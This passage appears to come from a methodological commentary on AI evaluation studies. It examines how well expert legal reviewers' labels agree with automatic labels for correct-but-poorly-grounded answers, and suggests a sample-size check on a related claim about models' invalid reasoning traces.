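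Three senior legal professionals independently reviewed 720 responses, 180 for each of four tasks and 120 from each of six models. Their majority labels matched the automatic ones on 627 responses (87.1%), for a kappa of 0.74. The researchers then calculated the share of correct decisions with incomplete grounds twice, keeping the responses and weights the same:

| Task | Automatic labels | Human labels | Change in points |
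|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball transactions | 35.6% | 37.4% | +1.8 |
| Policies | 43.0% | 41.9% | −1.1 |
| Contracts | 30.6% | 28.9% | −1.7 |
| Regulations | 33.3% | 33.1% | −0.3 |

No result changed by as much as two points, and the order of the tasks stayed the same. The scoring model still outperformed two alternatives trained only on whether answers were correct, by 8 and 13 points.

The agreement rate slightly overstates how consistent the labelling was. A response with a wrong decision counts as incomplete by definition, so the two sets of labels had to match on the 144 wrong decisions. All 93 disagreements were among the 576 correct decisions, where 84% of the labels matched and kappa was about 0.67. Roughly one in six of those labels changed, but the overall rates hardly changed, so changes in the two directions must have nearly cancelled out. In Xia's audit, the changes did not cancel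 out for integration failures, and the count fell from 74 to 16.

Errors that cancel out in a total still matter to anyone who uses the individual labels. They also may not cancel out in a comparison between models, because agreement with the experts ranged from 80% for one model's responses to 99% for another's. Zhao and colleagues publish the recalculated shares by task, not by model, so those shares don't show whether the errors affect such a comparison.

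The experts worked from the same lists of required grounds as the program, so both would repeat any mistake in a list, though the reviewers could report such mistakes. Their first review left 104 labels unresolved because someone questioned the reference material or no two reviewers agreed. A second review found no faults in the material and settled all 104. These labels were 14% of the sample, so it would be useful to recalculate the four shares with them set to each extreme.

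Bourigault could run the same test on the claim that 18% to 42% of each model's correct answers rest on invalid traces. At the published accuracies, 50 audited traces per model would include about 38 correct answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 21 from the small Qwen model. Changing one label would move Claude's rate by about three points and Qwen's by about five, so the test could detect only large errors in any one model's rate. All seven models together would have roughly 210 correct answers, enough to estimate the overall rate with a margin of about six points before weighting. If the annotators read the models' own traces, the labels for this calculation already exist.
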